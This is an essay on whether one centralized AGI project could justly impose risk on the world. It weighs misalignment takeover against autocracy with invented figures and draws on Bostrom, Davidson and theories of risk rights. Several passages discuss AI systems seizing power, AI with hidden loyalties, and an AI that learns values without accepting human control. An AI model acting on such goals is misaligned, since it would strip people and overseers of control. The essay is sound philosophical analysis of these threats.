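# The ethics of imposing catastrophic risk without consent: the case of a single, centralized AGI project

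## The choice between two risks, and what it means to impose a risk

A centralized AGI project would be the only project in a country, a bloc of countries or the whole world allowed to train the most capable AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do, and several companies are competing to build it. Some people who worry about where that competition leads would replace it with a single project, because they think a developer without rivals could go slowly. Critics reply that whoever ran the project might end up ruling everyone else. Both could be right, in which case the project would lower one danger to the world's population by raising another, and nobody would have asked those people whether they wanted the exchange. Moral philosophers call such acts risk imposition.

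"Centralized" has a fairly narrow meaning here. Developers first pre-train a large, general AI model on an enormous body of data, then adapt it to particular uses through later stages such as fine-tuning. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, calls development centralized when only one project does the pre-training. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) therefore counts several companies training their own models as multiple projects, even if a strict central body must approve each big step up in capability. It counts development as centralized if one project does all the pre-training and safety testing, even if that project must share its models with many private companies that fine-tune and sell them. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the dangers of a single project, considers a similar licensing scheme and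 argues that it would not solve the problem, because somebody still decides which companies get access and on what terms. The essay treats that single point of control as the core difficulty.

Misalignment risk is the probability that AI systems pursuing goals nobody intended will take control from humans or kill them. Autocracy risk is the probability that a small group of humans will use advanced AI to rule without effective checks, perhaps permanently. Reducing misalignment risk does not automatically reduce autocracy risk, because a would-be autocrat also needs AI systems that reliably do what their owners want.

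One project might lower misalignment risk because it removes a reason to hurry. A developer in a race wants new capabilities before its competitors have them, and safety work slows it down. Forethought particularly emphasizes the period between human-level and superintelligent AI, when a pause would be most valuable and would set a racing developer back the most. But centralizing would remove the check that rivals provide. No other project, at least in the West, would have comparable systems, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover that someone had given the models a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or faction. The project would also be closer to the government, which could make a coup easier. The size of both effects is disputed, and Forethought tentatively guesses that centralizing would do more harm than good.

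### American policy in December 2026

The United States has no single, centralized AGI project. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, is a task force and does not build AI, despite its name ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads the group, whose other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. MeriTalk (2026), a news site that covers government technology, describes its job as coordinating the administration's AI strategy and recommending how to oversee the technology. It has 120 days to do so, until about February 1, 2027. It may need that time because, as Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new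 AI playbook*, it must reconcile Cabinet factions that are fiercely at odds.

On November 5, the Justice Department announced its own body with a similar name. Its purpose is to coordinate the department's investigations and prosecutions involving AI, as the law firm Bracewell explains in *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), and it doesn't build AI either.

The administration has so far acted on the assumption that several companies will keep competing. In late September the leading developers signed a voluntary safety accord. On December 3 officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss how to carry it out, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set. By December 31 each company is to have both an outside auditor and an internal team checking the safety of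 its models. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The February recommendations could in principle propose merging the developers, but that would fit poorly with Clayton's remark, quoted in MeriTalk, that the government should stay informed without holding developers back.

Trump said that the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as to companies. This is a little like asking the public, but it falls well short of consent, and most of the people whom an American AGI project would expose to its risks live in other countries.

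Outside the task forces, people have argued mainly about ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and some senior administration officials have held preliminary talks with developers about acquiring shares or splitting profits. Adam Thierer reports both efforts in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and opposes them. He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalization. He thinks either kind would substitute political decisions for the experiments through which competing firms learn what works. He would rather address worries about AI with broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

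On the other side, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs cannot be its keepers. In May, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made a more limited case for nationalizing parts of the industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replied to them that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* falls in between, taking as its model the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public corporation that took charge of hydroelectric power in the American South. It also mentions golden shares, which would let a government veto a company's decisions when public safety is at stake.

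Most of this argument is about public ownership rather than centralization. If a government owned half of each of five companies, there would still be five projects, and a private monopoly would be a centralized project with no public ownership. The two issues are related, because a state that owned every developer outright could easily merge them. Ackerman's distrust of the present owners also matters for the comparison with a single project, because if a handful of executives could use advanced AI to escape every check on them, the risk of autocracy is well above zero while the companies are still competing.

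Some politicians oppose both a single AGI project and a race between several. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November that Representative Yassamin Ansari had called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. If a pause is possible, advocates of a single project have to show that it is better than a pause as well as better than a race.

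### Why imposing a risk is a puzzle

To impose a risk on someone is to raise her probability of suffering a harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has still imposed a risk on the people crossing the road, and most of us think he acted wrongly even if they never find out. The probability is raised relative to a baseline, the course of events with which we compare the act. The baseline is obvious for the driver, who could have stopped, but much less obvious for an AGI project, because the alternative may be other people's dangerous projects.

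Moral philosophers long preferred examples in which every outcome is certain. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it, in which case it will kill one, and the only question is whether you may divert it. The answers to such cases are hard to apply to acts that will probably harm nobody.

If I have a right that you not injure me, perhaps I also have a right that you not put me in danger of injury. The book *Imposing risk* (2017) starts from the observation that we subject one another to risk all the time. We do so when we drive to work, light a gas stove in a block of flats or board a train with a cold. Hardly any act is guaranteed to be safe for others, so a right against all risk would forbid almost everything. Asking permission would not solve this, since a driver cannot find and consult every pedestrian he might hit. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.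 *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* describes it as an influential criticism of the idea of such a right, and examines whether a threshold or a duty to compensate could rescue the right.

One can instead give up the right and permit an act that imposes risk whenever its total benefits exceed its total costs. Ordinary driving, stoves and trains easily pass this test. But under this rule, it doesn't matter who bears the costs. Suppose that a new chemical plant would save each of a million customers $50, and would give each of the hundred people who live downstream a one-in-fifty chance of a fatal cancer. We should expect two deaths. If the planners value a death at $10 million, the costs are $20 million and the benefits are $50 million. The rule therefore permits the plant, even if none of the hundred people buys the product and all of them object.

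Most work in this field looks for a principle that allows the commute but not the plant, since a strict right against being put at risk would forbid both and weighing total harms and benefits would permit both. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) calls this a persistent problem for rights-based theories and thinks a solution must respect the rights of both the people exposed to a risk and the people who impose it, who also have lives to lead.

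The plant illustrates four terms that philosophers use in these arguments. Aggregation is adding up gains and losses across different people to decide what is right, as the planners did. A complaint is an objection that one person can raise to an act on her own behalf, and its strength depends on how much she stands to lose. Each person downstream has a serious complaint against the plant, while no customer has a complaint worth more than $50 against cancelling it. Judging an act ex ante means judging it by each person's prospects beforehand, here a one-in-fifty chance of cancer. Judging it ex post means looking at how people fare in each possible outcome, and in the most likely outcomes somebody downstream dies.

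All of these ideas are harder to apply to a centralized AGI project than to the plant. On the roads, nearly everyone imposes risk and nearly everyone benefits from being free to do so, which makes it easier to believe that we could all accept the arrangement. With AGI, a few thousand people would impose the risk on billions, and no one could escape it by moving, as a family by the river might. Theories that try to justify a risk to each person exposed to it already have difficulty with new kinds of mass risk, such as climate change. The project would also increase one danger and reduce another, for the same people and by the same act, whereas the driver and the plant only add to the danger that other people face.

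### The worked example

It helps to have numbers, and the following ones are invented. They serve to illustrate arguments and are not estimates of anything.

There are 8 billion people, and the world either leaves AI development to several projects or hands it to one. Only one of three possible outcomes can occur. If misaligned AI takes over, each person loses 1 unit, which stands for their life or everything that makes it worth living. If an autocrat takes over, nine tenths of people lose half a unit each, because they survive but have much less freedom and no say. The remaining tenth, whom the autocrat would persecute, lose 1 unit each.

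| Outcome | Probability with several projects | Probability with one project | Loss to each of the nine tenths | Loss to each of the persecuted tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 10% | 7% | 1 | 1 |
| Autocracy | 5% | 9% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 85% | 84% | 0 | 0 |

A person's expected loss is the probability of each outcome multiplied by what she would lose in it, summed over the outcomes. For someone in the nine tenths:

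- with several projects, (0.10 × 1) + (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.125
- with one project, (0.07 × 1) + (0.09 × 0.5) = 0.115

Her expected loss falls by 0.01. For someone in the tenth:

- with several projects, (0.10 × 1) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.15
- with one project, (0.07 × 1) + (0.09 × 1) = 0.16

Her expected loss rises by 0.01, which is equivalent to a rise of one percentage point in her probability of losing everything. The single project is equivalent to lowering that probability by one point for each of the 7.2 billion people in the nine tenths and raising it by one point for each of the 800 million in the tenth.

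The project lowers the probability of an AI takeover by 3 percentage points and raises the probability of autocracy by 4. If a person's loss under autocracy is c times her loss under a takeover, her net gain from the project is 3 − 4c points. This is +1 when c is 0.5, zero when c is 0.75, and −1 when c is 1. Anyone who thinks a permanent autocracy would be more than three quarters as bad for her as an AI takeover should therefore oppose the project for her own sake, whether or not she expects to be persecuted.

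The total chance of disaster is slightly higher under the single project, at 16% rather than 15%. The nine tenths are still better off, because the project replaces some of the risk of the worst outcome with the risk of one that is half as bad for them. The other tenth are worse off, because both disasters are equally bad for them and the total risk is one percentage point higher.

The example assumes that people can tell beforehand which group they belong to. This is realistic for some, such as members of a minority that every plausible autocrat already hates, but less so for others, since nobody knows who the autocrat would be. If nobody could tell, each person would have a one-in-ten chance of being among the persecuted, and her expected loss from an autocracy would be 0.55. Beforehand, everyone would then stand to gain 0.8 points from the single project, but the same 800 million people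 would still suffer if the autocracy came.

It is unclear how seriously to take these probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that probabilities are clearly known only in textbook cases with fair dice and coins, and that almost all real decisions take place under uncertainty, where even a definite estimate may be wrong. There are no past AGI projects from which to count how many ended in dictatorship. The 10% for takeover is at least close to estimates people have given for similar dangers. Common Dreams cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, and researchers at Forethought put the probability of doom from misalignment below 10%. The changes attributed to the project, 3 points down and 4 points up, have no such support, and the result depends mostly on them. If a single project lowered the probability of takeover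 only to 8%, the nine tenths would gain nothing and each person in the persecuted tenth would be 2 points worse off.

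## The view that the project is justified if it lowers total expected harm

The simplest defense of the project is that people are in danger whether or not it goes ahead. In the worked example, if a government could create a single project but doesn't, everyone faces a 10% chance of an AI takeover and a 5% chance of autocracy. Since no option is safe, on this view the government should pick the one with the least expected harm. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences, see no important difference here between creating a danger and failing to remove one.

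However, nobody knows the consequences beforehand. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* describes actualism, the view that the moral value of a risky act depends on its actual outcome. Suppose an engineer decides not to reinforce a bridge before a very heavy load crosses it, despite a 50% chance of collapse. Actualism implies that the engineer did the right thing if the bridge holds, but this doesn't help an engineer who still has to decide. The standard approach is therefore to add up everyone's expected losses and choose the option with the lowest total. On this view, the founders of a single project could have acted rightly even if it ended in dictatorship.

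### The sum and the break-even rule

The previous section gave the expected loss for one person in each group. Multiplying by the number of people gives the totals:

- with several projects, (7.2 billion × 0.125) + (0.8 billion × 0.15) = 900 million + 120 million = 1,020 million units
- with one project, (7.2 billion × 0.115) + (0.8 billion × 0.16) = 828 million + 128 million = 956 million units

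The single project lowers total expected harm by 64 million units, which is like saving 64 million lives. Expected harm falls by 72 million units for nine tenths of the population and rises by 8 million for the persecuted tenth.

To generalize, let w be the harm an autocracy would do to the average person, divided by the harm an AI takeover would do. In the example, w is (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.55. If the project lowers misalignment risk by m and raises autocracy risk by a, it changes the average person's expected harm by aw − m. It therefore lowers expected harm only if w is less than m/a. In the example, m/a is 3/4, the same break-even value as for a single person, so the project lowers expected harm.

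The rule allows the project to add more autocracy risk than it removes misalignment risk if autocracy is sufficiently less bad than an AI takeover. The project's design also matters a great deal. If checks on its leaders held the rise in autocracy risk to 2 points, the break-even value would double to 1.5, and the rule would allow the project even if autocracy were somewhat worse than an AI takeover. Forethought thinks that the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters much more than whether there is one project or several. A consequentialist should also prefer a pause, or a well-regulated group of competitors, if either would bring the total below 956 million.

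Forethought says this trade-off is one way its guess against centralizing could be wrong. The harm from AI takeover, weighted by its probability, might outweigh the weighted harm from concentrated power. Forethought doubts this, but says it hasn't modeled the comparison. Such a model would need a value for w as well as the probabilities.

### Bostrom's argument for central control

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the fullest argument for considering strong central control despite the danger of tyranny. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We haven't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. He asks what would have happened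 if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Some people would have used one, and the materials would have been too common for any government to confiscate.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors, and they can't reliably solve coordination problems among themselves. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts events well short of extinction as devastation, such as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over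 a decade.

Some black balls would empower malicious individuals, while others would give powerful actors strong incentives to do dangerous things. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent AI in the second group. He illustrates these incentives with an altered history of the Manhattan Project. Suppose the physicists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed another ten years to settle the question. They might still have tested the bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first.

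Bostrom thinks that restricting technology and changing people's motives would each give only limited protection. The remaining options are much more effective policing and much stronger global governance. In the extreme version of such policing, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI would monitor the recordings. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. He says that one dominant superpower would in theory be enough for global governance, if it could impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency.

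Bostrom points out that treaties can take decades and surveillance systems years, while instructions for a new weapon might spread in days. We might therefore have to build a surveillance system before a specific danger appears and leave it mostly unused. He calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that building it is risky even if nobody intends to activate it. Requiring several independent parties to approve its activation would reduce the danger. But even if the system raised the overall risk of totalitarianism, he says, the protection might be worth that risk. A single AGI project would involve much the same trade-off.

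Bostrom has large reservations about this. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He says the case for central control is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that if a pernicious ideology captured it, political progress might end for good. He deliberately leaves most arguments against central control out of the paper and reaches no overall verdict. When the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticized his plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote, a commenter fairly objected that Bostrom discusses the downsides himself.

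Bostrom's argument also differs from the case for an AGI project in two ways. First, his central authority mainly stops other people from using dangerous technology, whereas an AGI project would build the technology itself and could cause the disaster by its own mistakes. Second, he thinks global governance is the remedy for races between states, and that stronger control at home might even make conflict worse. His argument therefore supports a worldwide project much better than an American or Western one, which would still have foreign rivals.

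### How bad an autocracy would be

The value of w may seem clearly less than 1, because a dictator's subjects are still alive. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. Most of them would presumably not say they had lost half of what makes life worth living, which suggests that 0.5 is, if anything, too high for the ordinary subject of an ordinary autocracy.

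80,000 Hours mentions several reasons an autocracy with advanced AI could be even milder, but doesn't find them particularly compelling. AI might make everyone rich if the rulers allowed it, and rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to censor people or torture dissidents. The rulers might even be decent people who took power reluctantly because the alternative was a reckless race. But people who are willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and those who start out with good intentions would face no consequences for abandoning them.

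Its historical example is the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. If we therefore expect an autocrat to persecute a quarter of the population rather than a tenth, w rises to (0.75 × 0.5) + (0.25 × 1) = 0.625, and the project still lowers expected harm. It would stop doing so only if the persecuted share reached half. I find this the most uncomfortable feature of the calculation, and it follows directly from counting an AI takeover as a total loss for everyone.

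Other changes reverse the result more easily. If ordinary subjects lost 0.75 units each instead of 0.5, w would be 0.775. If the persecuted tenth lost 3 units each, which is possible if prolonged torture is much worse than death, w would be 0.75. An AI takeover also might not be a total loss. If AI systems that seized power sometimes let people live tolerably, so that the average loss was 0.7 units, w would be 0.55/0.7, or about 0.79, even if the autocracy were no worse than assumed.

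Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards a value of w above 1. He argues that evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, while developers train AI systems to be kind and honest and can monitor them much more closely. The systems of early 2025 seemed to him considerably nicer than the average person. An AI that seized power would be one whose training had failed, but perhaps only in part, since it might have learned decent values without learning to accept human control. A human who would seize power is probably worse than average, and is more likely than an AI to be sadistic or vengeful. A human ruler might also make catastrophic blunders that a much more intelligent AI would avoid.

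Davidson calls *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* a rough research note and identifies a serious weakness in it. Developers will probably increasingly train AIs on tasks such as software engineering, with automatic rewards for success, and an AI can learn to succeed at those tasks without learning to be kind. In the LessWrong discussion of the note, a commenter recalled that several people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better than AI takeover.

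Part of this disagreement is about what w measures. Davidson mostly compares the futures that different rulers would create. But an AI might kill everyone now alive and then build a splendid civilization, and the people it killed would still have lost everything. His argument applies to the worked example only if AI systems that seized power would treat living people well, or if we also count what happens after those people have died.

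### Permanence and future generations

Past dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, his subjects rebelled or a foreign army invaded. 80,000 Hours explains why all of these might fail against an autocrat with advanced AI. Strikes and uprisings would have no force if AI systems did all the work and fighting. AI systems could also carry out a ruler's wishes long after his death, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that once people have invented all the major technologies, no new invention will upset the existing order. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds them might keep them indefinitely. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that the arrangement wouldn't last forever, because even a ruler of the whole Earth would face competition from alien civilizations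 in roughly a billion years. A regime that lasted that long would still weigh heavily in a calculation of expected harm.

An autocracy might instead reform itself. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* quotes an optimist who thinks it unlikely that a ruler would choose a dull future and never change his mind. It replies that he could ask his AI early on to modify him to make later changes of mind less likely. *All Watched Over* (2026) raises a similar doubt about institutions. It compares centralized routes to a decentralized future with bloody revolutions, which often lead to authoritarian regimes, and argues that we must distribute power from the start, in how we build and deploy AI. If so, a project's promise to hand over power once the danger has passed shouldn't lower our estimate of w by much.

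How long the autocracy lasts matters far more if we count future generations. Suppose there would otherwise be ten generations of 8 billion people, including ours. Suppose also that an AI takeover would kill everyone, and that each generation under autocracy would lose 0.55 units per person. The value of w then depends on whether people who would never be born count as having lost something.

| Whose losses count | How long autocracy lasts | w |
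|---|---|---|
| People alive now | One generation | 0.55 |
| All ten generations, including people whom a takeover prevents from being born | Ten generations | 0.55 |
| All ten generations, including people whom a takeover prevents from being born | Two generations | 0.11 |
| Only people who are actually born | Two generations | 1.10 |
| Only people who are actually born | Ten generations | 5.50 |

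If lives that never begin count as losses, a takeover is a total loss for all ten generations, and an autocracy that ends after two is a much smaller one. The project then looks excellent. But many people think that we don't harm anyone by failing to create them. On that view, a takeover harms only the people it kills, while an autocracy harms people for as long as it lasts, so the project raises total expected harm if the autocracy lasts much more than one generation.

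The second view faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. An autocracy would affect who met whom and when they had children, so most of the people born under it would never have existed without it. They couldn't truthfully say that it had made them worse off. Someone who concludes that it doesn't harm them can count only the harm to the present generation, which gives a w of 0.55. I suspect that most people would reject the premise that an act harms only those it makes worse off before accepting that ten generations of subjection harm almost nobody.

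Even those who count missing lives can't assume that survival is all that matters. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible futures differ in value, will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or losing control to AI. *How to make the future better* suggests that who rules could matter so much partly because a dictator probably wouldn't have the best moral views, and nobody with different views would be left for him to trade with. A commenter replied that competition among many powers could derail moral progress too. But if a permanent autocracy would waste 90% of the future's value and a takeover would waste all of it, w is 0.9, and the project fails the test even if the autocrat never kills anyone.

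### Objections to adding up expected harms

*Risk Ethics* objects that the expected-harm rule treats exposing yourself to a danger for some advantage as morally the same as exposing someone else to it. A climber may accept a 1% chance of death for a view. A guide who takes a client up the same route without disclosing the danger, because the guide will enjoy the view just as much, has done something terrible, even though the expected harm and benefit are the same.

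Consequentialists can support asking for consent in climbing and surgery because it leads to better results. People usually know better than others which risks are worth it to them, and nobody would hire climbing guides who gambled with their clients' lives. Consequentialists will say that nobody can ask everyone about an AGI project, and that the people who would refuse its risks can't opt out of the risks of a race to build AGI either.

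That reply leaves the consequentialist with a problem, because the people estimating the harm may be the ones who would end up in charge, and they have a motive to believe that autocracy under them would be mild. Honest disagreement also causes trouble. Bostrom describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which an unwise step becomes likely when many people can each take it alone, because only one of them has to misjudge it. If five groups could each start a project, and each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The consequentialist therefore has good reason to want outsiders to check the founders' estimates before anyone acts. But her reason depends on the check improving the results, so it would disappear if the founders' judgment were known to be reliable.

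As the chemical plant example showed, the rule also lets gains for some people offset losses to others. *Risk Ethics* contrasts a collectivist principle, which allows us to expose someone to a risk if the benefits to her or to others are greater, with an individualist principle, which requires a greater benefit to her. The single project easily passes the collectivist test but fails the individualist one, because each person in the persecuted tenth gets a higher expected loss and no compensating benefit.

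A consequentialist will reply that refusing the project also has victims, because it would spare the persecuted tenth some risk but leave nine times as many people each facing that much more. *Risk Ethics* grants that the individualist principle is no better as it stands, since it allows small minorities to block social progress. The consequentialist can also give extra weight to harms that fall on the worst off, but here she would have to count the persecuted tenth's losses at more than nine times their size to reject the project. Anyone who still thinks the project wrongs them needs a principled limit on adding up harms across people, which extra weighting doesn't provide.

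Finally, the rule can give enormous weight to tiny probabilities. Suppose we expect a thousand generations of 8 billion people and count missing lives as losses. Cutting the probability of an AI takeover by one in a million is then worth 8 million units. If an autocracy would last for only one generation, that cut would justify raising the probability of autocracy by about 0.18 percentage points, some 1,800 times as much. A project could therefore excuse a real loss of freedom by citing an improvement in safety that no one could measure.

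AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) extends this worry, arguing that people at AI companies who want to maximize the total wellbeing of all sentient beings might risk human extinction for the chance of a universe full of blissful AIs. One can accept the expected-harm rule without accepting that gamble, since the worked example counts only harm to living humans. But anyone who also counts very large future populations, human or digital, has to explain why those populations' interests shouldn't dominate every decision.

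The same kind of reasoning can also justify rejecting the project. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an autocracy would be a thousand times as bad as a takeover, perhaps because a sadist would rule forever. That possibility alone adds about 1 to w, raising it to roughly 1.55.

Consequentialists can reply that changes of 3 and 4 percentage points aren't tiny, and that ignoring small probabilities would be worse. If we ignored every risk below one in a million, a factory could impose a one-in-two-million chance of death on each of 8 billion people, and we should expect it to kill 4,000 of them. *Risk Ethics* notes that people commonly do the opposite and give large disasters more weight than their probability warrants. They worry more about plane crashes than car crashes, for example, although car crashes kill more people. Giving disasters extra weight wouldn't settle whether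 the single project is justified. Someone who especially wanted to avoid the worst outcome would favor the project because it makes an AI takeover less likely, while someone who wanted to avoid any disaster would oppose it because it slightly raises the total chance of one.

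## The view that risk may not be imposed without consent

On this view, the founders of a single AGI project would wrong the eight billion people they put at risk without consent, even if they had estimated every probability correctly and the project lowered total expected harm. Anyone exposed to the risk could still object that her life and liberty were at stake and that nobody had asked her. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on a competent patient without permission wrongs her even if the operation makes her healthier, because the decision was hers to make.

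Defenders of the view usually put it in terms of rights. If you have a right not to be injured by others, they have a duty not to injure you, even if someone else would benefit. Steigleder starts from Kant's idea that each person's dignity limits what others may do to her. He infers that everyone has an equal claim to whatever she needs to lead a self-determined life, including life itself, physical integrity and freedom. An autocrat who imprisoned his opponents would obviously violate that claim, but it is less obvious that an AGI project violates it just by making such an autocrat more likely.

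### Whether a risk can wrong someone it never harms

One answer is that only harm wrongs people. If the project ends well, nobody has lost anything, so nobody has a complaint. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry supplies part of the argument, which Steigleder illustrates with a toxin that makes a quarter of the workers who breathe it seriously ill. Suppose it harms only people with some bodily feature that doctors can't yet detect. Then it is already determined who will fall ill, and the other three quarters were never in danger. The 25% figure reflects the share of the group who will fall ill and our ignorance of who they are. Perry concludes that a risk is not in itself a harm, but he doesn't go on to say that it wrongs nobody. He thinks our interest in not being harmed gives us a second interest, in not being put at risk, and that rights can protect both.

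Steigleder replies to the harm-only view with an example. Smith and Jones find a pistol on a table, and neither knows whether it is loaded. Smith aims it at Jones, pulls the trigger and then discovers that the magazine is empty. Jones was never in danger, but Smith should not have done it, even if Jones didn't notice. Steigleder thinks the act should be judged by what a reasonable person would have had to assume at the time.

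Someone who thinks only harm wrongs people can agree that Smith behaved terribly but deny that he wronged Jones, just as a man who plans a murder but loses his nerve has wronged nobody. This seems strained, because if Jones found out, he would be entitled to an apology and a stranger in the next room would not. That suggests Smith did something to Jones in particular.

Philosophers disagree about how imposing a risk on people can wrong them even if it never injures them. Claire Finkelstein thinks the risk is itself a harm. If an airline lets a plane take off with a defective engine, she would say it has already made every passenger worse off, even if they all land safely. John Oberdiek thinks the risk reduces a person's autonomy. If someone hides traps in the ground around you, you have fewer safe ways to walk, even if you don't know about the traps and never step in one. Steigleder objects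 that workmen who dig holes in a pavement also leave you fewer ways to walk, but don't infringe your rights if they fence the holes properly. He thinks the problem with traps is simply that they are dangerous. On his account, people who have a duty not to kill you can't also be free to do anything that might kill you, so a right not to be harmed includes a qualified right not to be endangered.

Philosophers also disagree about whether duties depend on the facts or on the evidence, a dispute much like the one over actualism. In "Imposing Risks", Judith Jarvis Thomson considers a person who is about to give someone a pill that he believes is medicine but is a deadly poison. He ought not to give it if duties depend on the facts, but he ought to if they depend on the evidence, as Steigleder thinks, and he has good evidence that the pill is medicine.

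It matters whose estimate of the risk we use. Placani and Broadhead explain in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* that some philosophers take a probability to be the frequency of an event in a large class of similar cases, while others take it to be a person's degree of belief. There are no past AGI projects to count, so we are left with degrees of belief. If we put no constraints on these, the risk varies with each person's beliefs, and a founder who is sure of his own good character imposes no risk of autocracy by his own estimate. A right against risk therefore needs to use the estimate of a reasonable outsider who has seen the evidence, not that of the person imposing the risk.

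The harm-only view has a worse problem in this case, because it gives people a complaint only after the harm has occurred, when they could no longer seek redress. No one would be left to complain if the project led to an AI takeover that killed everyone, and if it led to a permanent autocracy, no court would be able to hear the victims' complaint.

### Rights that don't forbid everything

A right against every risk would forbid driving and gas stoves. This is known as the problem of paralysis. The simplest solution is a threshold of probability below which a risk violates no right. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) gives a good reason to think that some threshold exists. Nobody thinks he is obliged to stay at home, even though whenever he crosses a street there is a tiny chance that he will start a chain of events ending in global catastrophe, much as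 a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war.

It is much harder to say where the threshold lies, since even a tiny risk means thousands of expected deaths when billions of people face it. People could also get around a threshold by dividing a large risk into smaller ones. If the limit were one in a thousand, a developer could take a hundred separate steps, each just under the limit, and impose a total risk of nearly 10% without violating anyone's right.

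Another solution accepts that imposing even a small risk goes against people's rights but denies that this always makes it wrong. It relies on Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. If you take a stranger's boat to save a drowning child, you infringe the owner's property right but don't violate it, because you have sufficient justification. David McCarthy applies this distinction to risk. He accepts that we have a right against every risk of harm, and thinks this has no absurd consequences as long as the right isn't absolute. On this view, a careful driver infringes pedestrians' rights but is justified in doing so.

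But someone who infringes a right usually owes compensation. The boat's owner can at least expect you to pay for the fuel. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* argues that the threshold and a duty to compensate for every infringement both run into serious practical problems, and that paralysis looks fatal to the right unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. Under a duty to compensate, a commuter might owe a fraction of a cent to each of a thousand pedestrians after his morning drive, and he would have to find them all to pay them.

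This is a serious difficulty for a general theory, but it does little to help the founders of an AGI project. A neighbor who drills through the wall all night is clearly causing a nuisance, even though no exact number of decibels turns noise into one. In the worked example, the project adds 4 percentage points to everyone's probability of living under an autocracy. Any threshold that people would propose in order to permit driving and owning a stove would be far too low to permit that. The founders would have to argue that imposing the risk was justified.

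Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who has written extensively about risk, makes the need for a justification central. He proposes that everyone has a defeasible right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning one that holds unless a good enough reason overrides it. The person who imposes the risk has to supply the reason, and the person exposed doesn't have to prove that the risk is unreasonable. (Hansson's own test for a good enough reason concerns whether the whole system of risks is fair, and belongs with the theories of fair distribution.)

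### Steigleder's test for serious risks

Steigleder goes furthest in saying what might count as a good enough reason for imposing risk. His first principle is that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons. His second is that everyone has a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others. He ranks the first above the second because the person acting can choose whether to act, while the person exposed has to bear whatever results.

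He then asks which risks people may generally impose. Some are acceptable because harm is unlikely and would be minor or easy to compensate for, as when you drink coffee over a borrowed book that you could replace. Others could kill someone, but a careful person can control them, which is how he defends driving. He places all other risks under a general prohibition, including those that merely appear controllable and would affect a great many people if they materialized. The founders of an AGI project therefore can't defend it as a careful driver would, by saying that they have it under control.

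Steigleder allows three exceptions to the prohibition. The most obvious applies when the people affected have agreed explicitly, voluntarily and with adequate information. But agreement doesn't always suffice. A dying patient who accepts a dangerous operation authorizes the surgeon to perform it. A poor worker who accepts toxic fumes because he must feed his family doesn't authorize his employer to expose him to them if the employer could easily have made the work safer. The surgeon didn't create the patient's predicament, whereas the employer chooses to exploit the worker's predicament when he could relieve it.

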